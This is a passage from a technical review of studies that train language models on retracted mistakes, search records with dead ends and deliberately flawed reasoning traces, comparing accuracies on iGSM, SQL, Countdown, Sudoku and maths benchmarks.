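|---|---|
| Clean model | 77.7 |
| Clean model, beam search with 32 beams | 79.1 |
| Clean model, probe and up to 10 retries | 80.1 |
| Clean model, perfect detector and up to 10 retries | 85.1 |
| Clean model, perfect detector and up to 50 retries | 87.0 |
| Model pretrained at a retry rate of 0.5 | 93.6 |

The probe added only about two points. Better detection helped, but even a perfect detector with 50 retries left the clean model well behind the model trained on retry data. The perfect detector checks only whether a quantity is ready, so it can miss other kinds of mistakes. Resampling is also limited because deleting a sentence returns the model to the same text as before, and therefore to the same probabilities for what comes next. If wrong continuations have a total probability of 0.95, ten new attempts will all fail about 60% of the time. At 0.99, fifty attempts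 will all fail about as often.

In a retried trace, by contrast, the false start stays in the text. The model can take it into account in the next attempt, and it has practiced choosing a different step after a retraction. Ye and colleagues conjecture that correction requires the model to revise its internal calculations, which would explain why correction is harder than detection, but they did not examine those calculations.

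Asking a trained model to try again also helps little. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026), a study of small language models, reports an average accuracy gain of only 2.45% in a baseline where the models simply answer the same question a second time. Part of that gain came from multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, where learning that the first answer was wrong leaves fewer options.

### Small and large changes to the weights

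If the clean model already detects many of its mistakes, a little fine-tuning might be enough to teach it correction. Ye and colleagues tried this with LoRA, a cheap and common method that keeps each original weight matrix W frozen and learns a correction to it,

W + BA,

where B has only r columns and A has only r rows. The number r is the *rank*, and a low rank allows only simple changes.

The model did not learn correction through LoRA finetuning, although the amount of training was comparable to pretraining. With retry data at a rate of 0.2, the smallest LoRA update lowered accuracy at op 23 from 77.7% to 63.3%. The largest, with a rank of 256 in the attention layers, reached 78.8%. Masking helped here, raising accuracy with the smallest update to 74.3%, perhaps because a model that can change so little can't learn both to write false starts and to retract them.

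Updating all the weights worked. A model pretrained on clean data reached 88.3% after continued training on an equal number of tokens of retry data. Some of that gain may come from training for twice as long, but LoRA with a similar amount of extra training produced hardly any improvement.

In a control experiment by Ye and colleagues, a model pretrained on clean data still learned to correct errors when its training continued on retry data. At a retry rate of 0.1, it averaged 96.2% over all tests, the same as a model trained from the start on twice the usual amount of retry data. The later training had to change the weights substantially, so this fine-tuning took as much compute as pretraining. The result suggests a weaker conclusion than the one on their conference slide, which says that to learn to correct errors one "must pretrain a model with mistakes".

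### Cheap imitations of mistakes

Outside iGSM, a program usually can't tell which step would be a mistake. Ye and colleagues therefore tested two ways of faking mistakes from only a problem and its correct solution. In the simpler one, the program picks a random later step, names its quantity too early and retracts it. In the other, it picks from all the quantities in the problem that the solution hasn't mentioned yet, including those the solution never needs. Both methods sometimes retract a step that was possible at that point. The figures are average percentages over all tests, and the clean average is 91.8%.

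| Retry rate | Real mistakes | Later step named early | Any unmentioned quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 93.3 | 94.1 | 91.0 |
| 0.1 | 94.9 | 95.5 | 92.6 |
| 0.2 | 96.2 | 95.1 | 93.5 |
| 0.5 | 97.5 | 74.6 | 88.9 |

At low rates, naming a later step too early worked as well as making a real mistake. At a rate of 0.5, naming a step early did great harm, while real mistakes were at their most useful.

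False retractions are a likely reason. Suppose that several steps remain, all of them are ready, and any order is equally likely. Given the text so far, the first step named is a fake mistake with probability r. When r is 0.1, the training text continues after such a step 90% of the time, so continuing is clearly the most probable choice. When r is 0.5, the text retracts a valid step as often as it continues. Most real solutions have fewer ready steps, so the problem will usually be milder, but real mistakes never cause it, however frequent they are.

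The results with masking fit this explanation. Masking hides the fake mistake but not the "go back" token, so it should not help much, and the average at a rate of 0.5 was 73.1% with masking. The explanation also fits the milder damage from unmentioned quantities, because the program draws them from a larger pool and so picks a needed step less often. At low rates, however, the larger pool is a disadvantage, perhaps because the text also retracts quantities that are ready but unnecessary, so the model has to learn two reasons for a retraction.

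### Errors that accumulate

The rise from 78% to 94% suggests that the retry-trained model avoids or repairs roughly three quarters of the errors that the clean model makes. This is a rough estimate that is not in the paper. It assumes that each operation has the same independent probability e of an unrepaired error, and that any such error makes the answer wrong. Accuracy on a problem with op 23 is then (1 − e)²³, so e is about 1.1% at 78% accuracy and about 0.27% at 94%.

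The error rate per operation rises with problem length, so the assumption that it is constant fails. The clean model with the question first solved 99.3% of problems at op 15, which implies an error rate of about 0.05% per operation. At that rate it would have solved 99% of the problems at op 23, but it solved 78%. The implied error rate is 0.4% at op 20 and 1.1% at op 23. The extra steps therefore explain only a small part of the drop in accuracy, and most of it comes from each step becoming less reliable on problems longer than those in training. Retry data also counteracts this loss of reliability. At op 20 it raised accuracy from 92.4% to 98.7%, removing about five sixths of the implied errors.

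Researchers met a related problem much earlier in *imitation learning*, where a system learns to act by copying an expert's demonstrations. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, explains that a learner that makes a mistake may end up in situations that never occurred in the demonstrations, where it is likely to make another, so errors compound. For example, a car that has learned only from good driving has no examples of what to do when it is halfway off the road. If a first error occurs with a small probability e at each step and makes every later step wrong, a run of T steps contains about eT²/2 wrong steps on average. If the learner recovers at once, the average is about eT.

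The method in that paper, called DAgger, gives the learner examples of recovery. As *Global overview of Imitation Learning* (2018) describes it, the learner first copies the expert and then acts on its own. The expert gives guidance on the situations the learner reached. This guidance forms a new dataset, and the learner retrains on all the data so far before the cycle repeats.

Clean iGSM solutions are like demonstrations by an expert who never makes mistakes. None of them begins a quantity that isn't ready, so a model trained only on them has never seen what to do after making that mistake. Retry data includes both the mistake and the right response to it. The analogy with DAgger isn't exact, because DAgger collects situations that the learner itself gets into, whereas the iGSM program picks its false starts at random, and many of them may be mistakes that a trained model would never make.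 *SequenceMatch* (2023), an earlier attempt to give language models a backspace action, is closer to DAgger because it trains on sequences that the model has generated and keeps replacing them with new ones.

### Retractions in database queries

Ye and colleagues do not claim that their artificial data would directly improve commercial models. In *RetrySQL*, Raczkowska, Belluzzo and colleagues (2025) tested retry data on a more practical task, translating English questions into database queries in SQL. They used BIRD, a benchmark that pairs questions with correct queries. It has no written reasoning, so they had GPT-4o generate reasoning steps for 9,135 training examples. They checked 100 of these and found no errors, which is compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%.

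They used the kind of mistake that is easy to generate. Before a correct step, they inserted a complete later step followed by a "go back" token, at most once per step. They continued training all the weights of OpenCoder 1.5B, an open coding model with 1.5 billion parameters. To score an answer, they ran the model's query and the correct one on the same database and compared the results. The table gives accuracy in percent on 1,534 test questions and on the ones labeled "challenging" in BIRD.

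| Retry rate | All questions | Challenging questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 54.7 | 39.5 |
| 0.1 | 56.5 | 36.8 |
| 0.2 | 58.7 | 40.3 |
| 0.3 | 58.7 | 43.3 |
| 0.4 | 56.8 | 34.6 |
| 0.5 | 57.6 | 37.8 |

Training with retries beat clean training overall at all five retry rates. The largest gain was four points, or about 61 more correct answers. On the challenging questions, three of the five rates did worse than clean training, with no clear pattern. Raczkowska and colleagues report very small margins of error, but these measure variation between repeated answers from one trained model, not between training runs. The iGSM results suggest that variation between training runs can be much larger.

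They point out that difficulty in BIRD does not track the number of reasoning steps, so we shouldn't expect the gains to be concentrated on hard questions as they are in iGSM. Their dataset was also small and fixed, while the iGSM models kept getting new problems. Both points are reasonable, but they also mean that the study does not test the most striking iGSM result, the gain on problems longer than those in training. Raczkowska and colleagues call the benefit of retry data "a universal law", which is a much broader claim than two tasks can support.

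The SQL study repeats two of the other iGSM experiments. A probe on the original OpenCoder model distinguished correct steps from prematurely named ones with 82% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. LoRA on retry data did worse than full training on clean data at every rank, from 11.7% at rank 8 to 50.1% at rank 64. Raczkowska and colleagues say this confirms that LoRA can't teach correction, but the comparison changes both the training method and the data. They don't report LoRA on clean steps, which might have scored just as badly, so the failure may have nothing to do with retractions.

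### Repair or extra labels

The gains could arise because the model makes as many mistakes as before but repairs them at test time, or because it makes fewer mistakes. It might make fewer because each retraction in the training text works as an additional label. A clean trace shows which step came next, but it doesn't distinguish the other steps that were possible from those that were not. A retraction also shows that a particular quantity was not yet ready to be computed at that point. This could improve the model's choice of steps even if the model never retracted anything itself.

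The small number of retractions at test time seems to favour labels over repairs as the explanation, but a modest number of successful repairs would be enough to explain the improvement, because the clean model fails on only 22% of problems at op 23. The published counts allow a rough check for the medium version with the question last. The last column shows how many points of accuracy repairs would explain if every retraction in a solved problem had rescued a solution that would otherwise have failed, and no solution had more than one retraction.

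| Retry rate | Accuracy (%) | Gain over clean (points) | Retractions per solved problem | Most that repairs could explain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83.9 | 6.2 | 0.06 | 5.0 |
| 0.1 | 90.6 | 12.9 | 0.15 | 13.6 |
| 0.2 | 91.6 | 13.9 | 0.22 | 20.2 |
| 0.5, masked | 94.8 | 17.1 | 0.34 | 32.2 |

At a rate of 0.05, there are slightly too few repairs to explain the whole gain, but rounding and random variation in training could account for the difference. At the higher rates, repairs could explain the whole gain. The low counts therefore don't rule out repair, but they don't establish it either. Some retractions may only copy the false starts in the training text, without saving a solution that would have failed, and some solutions may contain several retractions.

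The model also retracts far more often in solutions that end in a wrong answer. At a rate of 0.05, it made 0.64 retractions per wrong solution at op 23, ten times as many as per correct solution. This suggests that retractions are a response to difficulty and not just a habit from the training text. But they often fail, since by the same counts about two thirds of retractions at this rate occurred in solutions that still ended up wrong.

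Raczkowska and colleagues considered the same problem for SQL, where the additional steps might simply make a small dataset more varied. They found that the trained model gave its own tokens lower and more variable probabilities before a "go back" token than after it, and concluded that the model had learned to correct itself. But a model that merely reproduced the frequencies in its training data would show the same pattern. A program chose the mistakes at random from the later steps, so no model could predict them with confidence, while the step after a retraction is always correct. The measurement therefore doesn't show that the corrections caused the gain in accuracy.

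A simple way to separate the explanations would be to set the probability of the "go back" token to zero in a trained model. The model would then have to continue with every quantity it named too early. If accuracy at op 23 fell from 94% to about 78%, repair would explain the whole gain. If accuracy stayed near 94%, the benefit would come from the labels. Another test would change the training data to keep every solution free of mistakes and add statements after it about which quantities had been ready at which points. A model trained on this text would get the same information without seeing a retraction, so any gain could not come from learning to go back.

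## Training on search records that include dead ends

In retry data, a wrong step stops before any calculation, and the correct step soon follows. A *search record* contains much longer detours. It shows a program making a legal move, continuing from it until it gets stuck, returning to an earlier point and trying another branch.

*To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* has a Countdown example with the numbers 96, 11, 78 and 22 and the target 16. The direct solution takes three moves:

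> 96 − 78 = 18. 22 ÷ 11 = 2. 18 − 2 = 16.

In shortened form, the search record runs:

> 96 − 78 = 18, leaving 11, 22 and 18. Try 22 − 11 = 11, leaving 18 and 11. 18 − 11 = 7, no. 18 + 11 = 29, no. Go back to 11, 22 and 18. Try 18 − 11 = 7, leaving 22 and 7. 22 − 7 = 15, no. 22 + 7 = 29, no. Go back to 11, 22 and 18. Try 22 ÷ 11 = 2, leaving 18 and 2. 18 − 2 = 16, solved.

All nine calculations are correct, but six don't lead to a solution. This is a *depth-first* search, which follows one branch to its end before trying another. A *breadth-first* search develops several partial solutions side by side. In one breadth-first record that Gandhi and colleagues print, the program makes 31 calculations to find a three-move solution.

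### Search records against direct solutions

Gandhi and colleagues showed early on that a model can learn more from such records than from clean solutions. They generated 500,000 Countdown records with twelve search programs, some depth-first and some breadth-first. The programs used simple rules to pick promising branches, such as how close the sum of the remaining numbers was to the target, and discarded the others. As a result, they solved only 57% of the problems, and the remaining records never reach a solution.

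The researchers trained a 250-million-parameter model from scratch on these records, and an identical model on direct solutions to all 500,000 problems. The search-trained model solved 51.27% of new problems and the direct one 25.73%, although the search records contained only about 285,000 correct solutions. The search-trained model still made about two arithmetic errors per record.

Further training on its own output made the model more accurate. In one method, the model generated 100,000 correct records, and the researchers fine-tuned it on them. Three rounds of this raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct and short records raised it by about 6 points. The improved models also solved about 36% of a sample of training problems on which the original search had failed, and about 4% of a sample that none of the twelve programs could solve.

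Gandhi and colleagues see the 4% as a sign that the models may discover new search strategies. But a model that sometimes departed from the programs' rules at random would also solve some of these problems, because they are hard only for programs that discard branches. An exhaustive search of the 1,152 paths would solve all of them. A follow-up, *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024), combines the two kinds of training text by inserting the steps of the best solution into the model's own failed searches, so that each correct step follows some unsuccessful exploration.

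The search-trained model scored 51% and the direct model 26%, but this gap may come from extra computation rather than from better reasoning learned from dead ends. The direct model writes three moves and stops, while the search-trained model can write up to 4,096 tokens and test dozens of combinations. A fairer comparison would let the direct model use the same amount of computation.

### The same computation spent on several attempts

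Tian Qin and colleagues made that comparison in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*. They trained pairs of small models from scratch, with 17 million parameters for Countdown and 38 million for Sudoku. One model in each pair learned from depth-first search records. The other, the direct model, learned from the same records with the dead ends removed, and only from problems that the search had solved. At test time, the search-trained model wrote one long record, while the direct model sampled many short solutions and was counted as solving the problem if any of them was correct.

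They estimated the computation for N traces of T tokens each as

N × L × [cT + dT(T + 1)/2],

where L is the number of layers, d is the width of the network and c is a fixed cost per token in each layer. The last term grows with the square of the length because each token attends to all the tokens before it. One long trace therefore costs more than several short ones with the same total length. For the Countdown model, the formula makes one record of 4,096 tokens as expensive as about 23 attempts of 256 tokens, although it is only 16 times as long as one of them.

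With equal computation, the direct model did better on Countdown at every budget, and the search-trained model did better on Sudoku. With the largest budget, the search-trained model solved 102 of 200 Countdown test problems (51%), about the same as the much larger model that Gandhi and colleagues trained, so it wasn't unusually weak. The direct model did better on Countdown because it could try each problem more than once.

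Qin and colleagues give two reasons why training on search records limited the Countdown model's accuracy. One is that the model imitated a mediocre depth-first search program, which solved only 57% of the training problems. The model tended to make many mistakes on the same problems as the program. Increasing the model's size from 3 million to 144 million parameters did not help, whereas the direct model improved with size. Training on a mixture of 32 search strategies raised accuracy, but not to the level of the direct model.

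The other reason is that the records spell out too much. When Qin and colleagues left out one step of each search, so that the model had to calculate it internally, the model solved 124 of the 200 problems and roughly matched the direct model. By their own counts, it missed 19 of the 102 problems that the original search-trained model had solved, although they say it solved all of those and more.

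The direct model's extra attempts are also useful only if something outside the model can pick out the correct one. A program can do this instantly in Countdown, while the search-trained model has to compare each result with the target itself. When Qin and colleagues instead chose the most frequent answer among the attempts, the direct model did about as well as with a single attempt. They point out that voting suits Countdown poorly, because a problem can have several correct solutions that split the vote. Still, the Countdown result applies to tasks with a quick and reliable check, which many reasoning tasks lack.

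Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers changed the comparison again. The search-trained Countdown model solved nearly 70% of the test problems, compared with 57% for the program it had learned from, and its searches became less like the program's. A poor search in the training data therefore doesn't permanently limit a model. The direct model now solved 82 of 200 problems (41%, though the paper prints 42.5%) at the first attempt, but its attempts became so similar that making more of them helped little. *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (2026), a theoretical study of learning to backtrack, reports that its results agree with the finding that reinforcement learning greatly helps models that can backtrack.

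### Deep and shallow problems

Qin and colleagues attribute the difference between the games to search depth. A Countdown problem with four numbers takes three moves. Their Sudoku boards start with only about 20 of 81 cells filled, which leaves well over 50 moves.

As an invented example, suppose a direct model chooses each Countdown move correctly 60% of the time. It completes a three-move solution in about 22% of attempts, and ten independent attempts find a solution 91% of the time. Now suppose the model fills each Sudoku cell correctly 95% of the time and has 55 cells to fill. It completes the board in only 6% of attempts, and ten attempts, which take 550 moves, succeed 46% of the time. Each new attempt also discards all the cells that were right, whereas a model that backtracks can keep them and redo only what followed the mistake.

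But the games also differ in the quality of their training records. The Sudoku program, which combines depth-first search with standard human solving techniques, completed about 98% of its boards, so imitating it is a much better strategy than imitating a program that fails on 43% of its problems.

To test the effect of depth, Qin and colleagues changed each game. In *stacked Countdown*, the player gets eight numbers and must first combine four of them to make the fifth, then use the remaining four to reach the target. This doubles the depth without greatly increasing the number of paths. The direct model's lead shrank a lot, and at some budgets the search-trained model overtook it. For Sudoku, they filled in ten more cells to reduce the depth. The search-trained model's lead shrank with 38 million parameters, but the results with 17 million were unclear.

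The search program should solve at least as many of the easier Sudoku boards as before, so worse records are unlikely to explain the smaller lead. But the two models' scores might be closer on easier boards because both solve more of them, and each test used only 200 problems. Depth is the better-supported explanation, though the quality of the records probably contributes.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, varied the number of dead ends. They fine-tuned pretrained models on artificial traces with a fixed number of dead ends, each followed by a return to the last sound decision, and then applied reinforcement learning. Besides Countdown and Sudoku, they used Arc-1D, in which the model must infer the rule that changes one row of numbers into another. The table gives accuracy in percent after both stages.

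| Task and model | No detours | One | Two (Sudoku: five) | Three (Sudoku: ten) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arc-1D, Qwen2.5-3B | 90.1 | 86.9 | 86.1 | 84.8 |
| Arc-1D, Qwen2.5-7B | 94.1 | 92.1 | 89.3 | 91.4 |
| Arc-1D, Llama3.2-3B | 91.5 | 85.3 | 87.2 | 82.6 |
| Countdown, Qwen2.5-3B | 38.9 | 69.7 | 60.8 | 32.4 |
| Countdown, Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 59.4 | 57.7 | 31.4 |
| Countdown, Llama3.2-3B | 37.6 | 63.0 | 48.2 | 44.4 |
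| Sudoku, Qwen2.5-3B | 14.4 | 0.0 | 28.9 | 0.0 |
| Sudoku, Qwen2.5-7B | 11.8 | 20.8 | 32.1 | 28.0 |
| Sudoku, Llama3.2-3B | 9.6 | 23.4 | 25.2 | 26.9 |

The best number of detours was zero for Arc-1D, one for Countdown and five or ten for Sudoku. Cai and colleagues conclude that harder problems need more backtracking in the training data. The Countdown result is the most convincing, because all three models did best with one detour and the gains were large. A newer model, Qwen3.5-2B, did too, scoring 47.6% with one detour and 35.2% with none.

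The Sudoku results are much less orderly. The smaller Qwen model scored zero with one detour, 28.9% with five and zero again with ten, which looks more like unstable training than a dependence on the number of detours. Three tasks are also too few to establish a rule about difficulty, since Arc-1D differs from the other two in ways besides being easier. Because every score was measured after reinforcement learning, the table can't show whether the detours improved the fine-tuned models or only made them better starting points for it.

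### Deleting the failed branch

A search record normally keeps its dead ends in the text, where they use up space and computation. Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026), in *Search, Fail, Recover*, delete them instead. Their model gives each step a number. To abandon a branch, it outputs a backtrack action with the number of an earlier step and a reason. The surrounding program then removes everything after that step from the context and inserts a short note with the reason for the failure, the first step of the deleted branch and the step where the branch went wrong.

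The note solves a problem that limited the clean iGSM model in Part 2.2, which retried from exactly the same text after each deletion. With the note, the text before the second attempt also names the branch that failed.

Beresnev and colleagues first fine-tuned a model on correct solutions. They then let it explore while an exact checker judged each step, and turned both the successful and the failed branches into training examples. They repeated this cycle, starting near the end of each solution and gradually moving back to its beginning. The main tests used Qwen3-4B on 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved, with ranges covering two ways of exploring.

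| Training | Mixed difficulty | Hardest puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 0 |
| Correct solutions only | 65 | 48 |
| One fine-tuning run on all the collected branches | 69–74 | 55–56 |
| Repeated cycles of exploration and training | 81–82 | 54–66 |

Scores on mixed puzzles rose 17 points, from 65% to 82%. But a fresh model trained once on the same collected branches gained only 4 to 9 points, so much of the improvement came from the repeated cycles. The collected examples also included new successful branches, so the failed branches alone can't account for even the smaller gain.

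In tests on the mixed puzzles, Beresnev and colleagues found that models did notably better with the note. Training on the failed branches for three passes instead of one helped the model choose better points to return to, but models trained in repeated cycles usually solved fewer puzzles. A model can evidently get better at choosing where to backtrack without getting better at continuing from there.

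The Sudoku models learned all this through QLoRA, a memory-saving form of LoRA, whereas Ye and colleagues found that LoRA could not teach correction on iGSM. The results don't necessarily conflict, because the iGSM model was trained only on clean solutions, while Qwen3-4B had general pretraining that may have included many corrections.

The largest gain came on a task that forces the model to backtrack. The model has to find its way through a graph while seeing only the exits from its current position, so it often can't recognise a dead end before entering it. A 0.6-billion-parameter model solved 3.8% of these problems after training on only correct paths and 76.5% after training on failures as well. This shows that a model can learn to recover when recovery is essential, but it is weaker evidence about tasks that a better solver could complete without a mistake.

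Blocksworld, a puzzle about restacking blocks, is such a task. Accuracy rose from 29.4% to 50.4%, a gain of 21 points, although the paper's abstract gives 13. The new model backtracked in only a little over 11% of the tasks that it alone could solve, so the additional training must have improved its choice of moves. This supports the view that mistakes in training data can work as extra labels, but the successful branches in the data could have had the same effect.

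### Signals of a lost branch

To backtrack at the right time, a model needs some internal signal that its current branch has failed. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, looked for one in a model with 3 million parameters, small enough to examine every layer. They trained it from scratch on a harder version of Countdown, in which the player combines some or all of six numbers to reach a target between 100 and 999. Each search record marks a return to an earlier state with the word BACK and ends with an expression that equals the target.

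Training directly on these records produced a model that made arithmetic errors and repeated itself. The researchers therefore first trained it on about 6.9 million random searches, which contained valid moves and backtracking but did not have to reach the target. Its answers were correct 25% of the time after this stage and 71% after fine-tuning on purposeful searches.

They then trained probes to predict from the model's internal activity whether its final answer would be right. They scored each probe by the probability that it ranks a random successful record above a random failed one, so guessing scores 0.5. The probes did better than chance early in the record and reached about 0.94 by the end.

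However, a probe can predict correctly without detecting a failed branch. Before the search begins, the numbers and target alone may show how easy the problem is. By the end, the model has written most or all of its answer, so its activity should reflect whether the answer works. The middle of the record is more informative, and predictions improved steadily there.

The researchers also used a more local label, which records whether the target is still reachable from the current numbers without going back. Their example has the inputs 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and the target 425. The target is still reachable after starting with 6 × 75 = 450 (10 × 3 = 30, 50 ÷ 10 = 5, 30 − 5 = 25 and 450 − 25 = 425), but they say it isn't. This may be only a slip in the illustration, but it is a reason to check the labels, which they describe as exact.

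Nwadike and colleagues tested whether the signal could improve the search. While the model was writing, they pushed its activity in the direction associated with correct reasoning. They tried several ways of finding this direction and applied it at different places in the network, but no version consistently helped. In the main tests on attention heads, which used 256 problems, the best version corrected 5 wrong answers but made 3 right ones wrong. Another version corrected 3 answers and made 7 right ones wrong.

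Samples of this size could miss an improvement of about a point, but they would probably show a large one. As with the iGSM probe in Part 2.2, the researchers could read information about an error from the model's activity but could make little use of it. The steering study tested only simple pushes in a fixed direction, so the model may use the same information in a more complicated way.

### Errors, length and computation

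A model trained on search records may do better because it learns from failed branches, because its training text is longer, or because it usually performs more computation at test time. Gandhi and colleagues changed all three together. They gave both models the same number of training steps, but a search record can contain ten times as many calculations as a direct solution. The search-trained model therefore had much more practice at arithmetic, which might have helped even if none of the extra calculations had been part of a failed search.

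Qin and colleagues equalised computation at test time, but this removes only one of these differences, because their search-trained models still learned from much longer texts. Adding detours one at a time doesn't separate the effect of errors from that of length either, because every detour makes the trace longer. Cai and colleagues' Countdown results show that length alone is not enough to improve performance, since both Qwen2.5 models did worse with three detours than with none. But too many detours could also cancel a benefit of length by teaching the model to make unnecessary detours.

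A better control would replace each dead end with correct calculations of the same length that are not part of a search, such as sums on unrelated numbers. If a model trained on this text did as well as one trained on real search records, training on the dead ends would have given no extra benefit. Another control would pair each Countdown problem with the search record of a different problem, followed by the right answer. Models trained on Wilson mazes did as well with swapped records as with real ones, so a gain from search records doesn't prove that a model learned how to search. The models in each comparison would also need the same number of training tokens and the same amount of computation at test time.

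## Fine-tuning pretrained models on flawed written reasoning

Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 also write traces with dead ends and backtracking, but these traces are in ordinary prose and are often thousands of words long. Fine-tuning an existing model on a few thousand of them makes it write long traces too. No program can check every step in these traces, so developers usually keep the ones with a correct final answer and discard the rest. Several studies have trained models on traces with wrong final answers, or on deliberately damaged traces, and most of the models still improved.

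### Random digits and shuffled steps

*LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao et al., 2025) first shows how little undamaged data a model needs. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on 17,000 correct traces from DeepSeek-R1, which are the "demonstrations" of the title. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, rose from 16.7% to 56.7%.

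For the damage experiments, the researchers used 4,618 maths traces with right answers from another open reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview. Each trace has a long section of thoughts, with checks and changes of approach, followed by a tidy step-by-step solution. The researchers replaced digits with random ones, or removed sentences containing words such as "wait" and "but". They also had a language model split the thoughts into steps at each check or change of approach. They then deleted some steps, replaced some with steps from other problems, or shuffled them, and left the final solution intact. A further training set contained 4,618 traces in which QwQ reached a wrong answer.

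The table gives accuracy in percent on AIME and averaged over four sets of maths problems.

| Training traces | Extent of damage | AIME 2024 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before fine-tuning) | | 16.7 | 54.2 |
| Undamaged | | 40.0 | 66.3 |
| Wrong final answers | all traces | 30.0 | 63.1 |
| Random digits | 20% | 30.0 | 64.5 |
| | 50% | 36.7 | 64.2 |
| | 70% | 30.0 | 62.0 |
| | 100% | 0.0 | 2.7 |
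| Keywords removed | 20% | 33.3 | 62.3 |
| | 50% | 36.7 | 65.9 |
| | 100% | 33.3 | 63.0 |
| Steps shuffled | 33% | 33.3 | 62.3 |
| | 67% | 26.7 | 57.2 |
| | 100% | 23.3 | 56.1 |
| Steps deleted | 33% | 23.3 | 62.3 |
| | 67% | 26.7 | 53.5 |
| | 100% | 13.3 | 49.5 |
| Steps from other problems | 33% | 33.3 | 63.7 |
| | 67% | 20.0 | 52.0 |
| | 100% | 10.0 | 44.5 |

The paper reports an average of 56.7 for the model before fine-tuning, but the four scores it is based on average 54.2. Measured from 54.2, training on undamaged traces added 12.1 points and training on wrong-answer traces added 8.9, or 73% as much. Most of the difference comes from three AIME problems, so it could be chance. The keyword results also suggest that gaps of three points mean little, since removing a fifth of the keywords did more harm than removing all of them.

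The digit results follow the same pattern as the addition experiments, where the right digit only had to be the most common one. The right digit is still the most common when 70% of digits are replaced, but not when all of them are. With all digits replaced, accuracy fell to 2.7%, so the model had evidently learned to write arbitrary digits, even in its answers.

Li and colleagues conclude that a model learns from the structure of a trace and that the content of individual steps has little effect, but their table supports a narrower claim. When they changed a third of the steps, accuracy fell by three or four points, about as much as when they used wrong answers or randomized 70% of the digits. Changing the order of steps did more harm only when it affected at least two thirds of them. The percentages also aren't comparable, because exchanging a step replaces all its words and numbers, while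 changing a digit leaves the sentence readable. Exchanged steps also have the wrong content for the problem.

Shuffling is the cleanest test of order because it keeps every sentence. Shuffling all the steps left only 1.9 of the 12.1 points. A shuffled step refers to results that the trace hasn't reached yet, so training teaches the model to write steps that don't follow from the text before them. After training, over 92% of the model's responses began with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", although there was nothing to reconsider. This is probably because the cutting method split the thoughts at changes of direction, so many steps start with such a word, and any of them can come first after shuffling.

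Fine-tuning on maths solutions can itself lower accuracy, so the score before fine-tuning is not the only sensible baseline. When Li and colleagues trained the same model on short published solutions, its average on the four tests fell to 43.8%. Training it on traces with all the thoughts deleted, leaving only the tidy solution, gave 49.5%. Relative to that score, fully shuffled thoughts raised accuracy by 6.6 points, while thoughts from other problems lowered it by 5 points. Using thoughts from other problems is similar to swapping traces, and the drop agrees with the iGSM result, where swapped traces did worse than none, rather than with the maze result.

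### Wrong traces against human solutions

Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, compared wrong traces with solutions written by people. Their teacher model, Gemma-2-27B-IT, wrote 64 solutions to each training problem. They chose one with a right answer and one with a wrong answer where possible, then fine-tuned smaller models on each kind. The tasks were GSM8K, the harder competition problems of MATH, short Python programs from MBPP, and Countdown, which has no human solutions. A program counted as wrong if it failed at least one test.

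The training sets for GSM8K had only 594 examples each, because the teacher rarely failed on those problems. The table gives each model's best accuracy during training, in percent. The last column is for training on human solutions that the teacher had reworded.

| Task and model | Human | Right answer | Wrong answer | Human, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Gemma-2-2B | 29 | 38 | 40 | – |
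| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 39 | 58 | 59 | – |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 70 | 70 | 69 | – |
| MATH, Gemma-2-2B | 17 | 23 | 19 | 20 |
| MATH, Gemma-2-9B | 30 | 34 | 32 | 37 |
| MATH, Llama-3.1-8B | 19 | 22 | 23 | – |
| MATH, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 56 | 52 | 53 | – |
| MBPP, Gemma-2-2B | 22 | 29 | 26 | 28 |
| MBPP, Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 49 | 43 | 45 |
| MBPP, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 47 | 45 | 46 |
| Countdown, Gemma-2-2B | – | 36 | 16 | – |
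| Countdown, Llama-3.1-8B | – | 38 | 21 | – |
| Countdown, Qwen2.5-1.5B | – | 34 | 18 | – |

Fine-tuning on wrong-answer traces beat fine-tuning on human solutions in eight of the ten comparisons. The exceptions were Qwen on GSM8K and MATH, where it already scored 69% and 53% before fine-tuning.

The GSM8K gains of 11 and 20 points are hard to dismiss, but the evidence from MATH is weaker. Choosing the best score on the test questions favours runs whose accuracy fluctuates. In the averages the paper also reports, Llama scored 15% on MATH after training on wrong traces and 17% after training on human solutions. The human solutions were also a weak baseline. With four solved examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning, Gemma-2-2B scored 17% on MATH and Llama 19%, the same as their best scores after training on human solutions.

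Right answers still mattered on some tasks. On Countdown, models trained on traces with right answers scored 16 to 20 points higher than those trained on traces with wrong answers, even though the same teacher wrote both sets and every wrong trace followed the rules of the game. On GSM8K, the two sets produced nearly equal scores.

### Closeness to the model's own distribution

Chandra and colleagues propose two reasons why wrong traces work so well. One is that the traces are close to the student's own distribution, meaning that the student gives their tokens a fairly high probability before training on them. The initial training loss is a rough measure of this. For Gemma-2-2B on MATH, it was 0.86 with human solutions and about 0.58 with the teacher's traces, whether the traces' answers were right or wrong.

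To test this explanation, the researchers asked the teacher to reword the human solutions without adding details or errors. Accuracy rose for every model in the table's last column. Gemma-2-9B improved from 30% to 37% on MATH, a better result than with the teacher's own traces that reached the right answer, and Qwen improved from 28% to 46% on programs.

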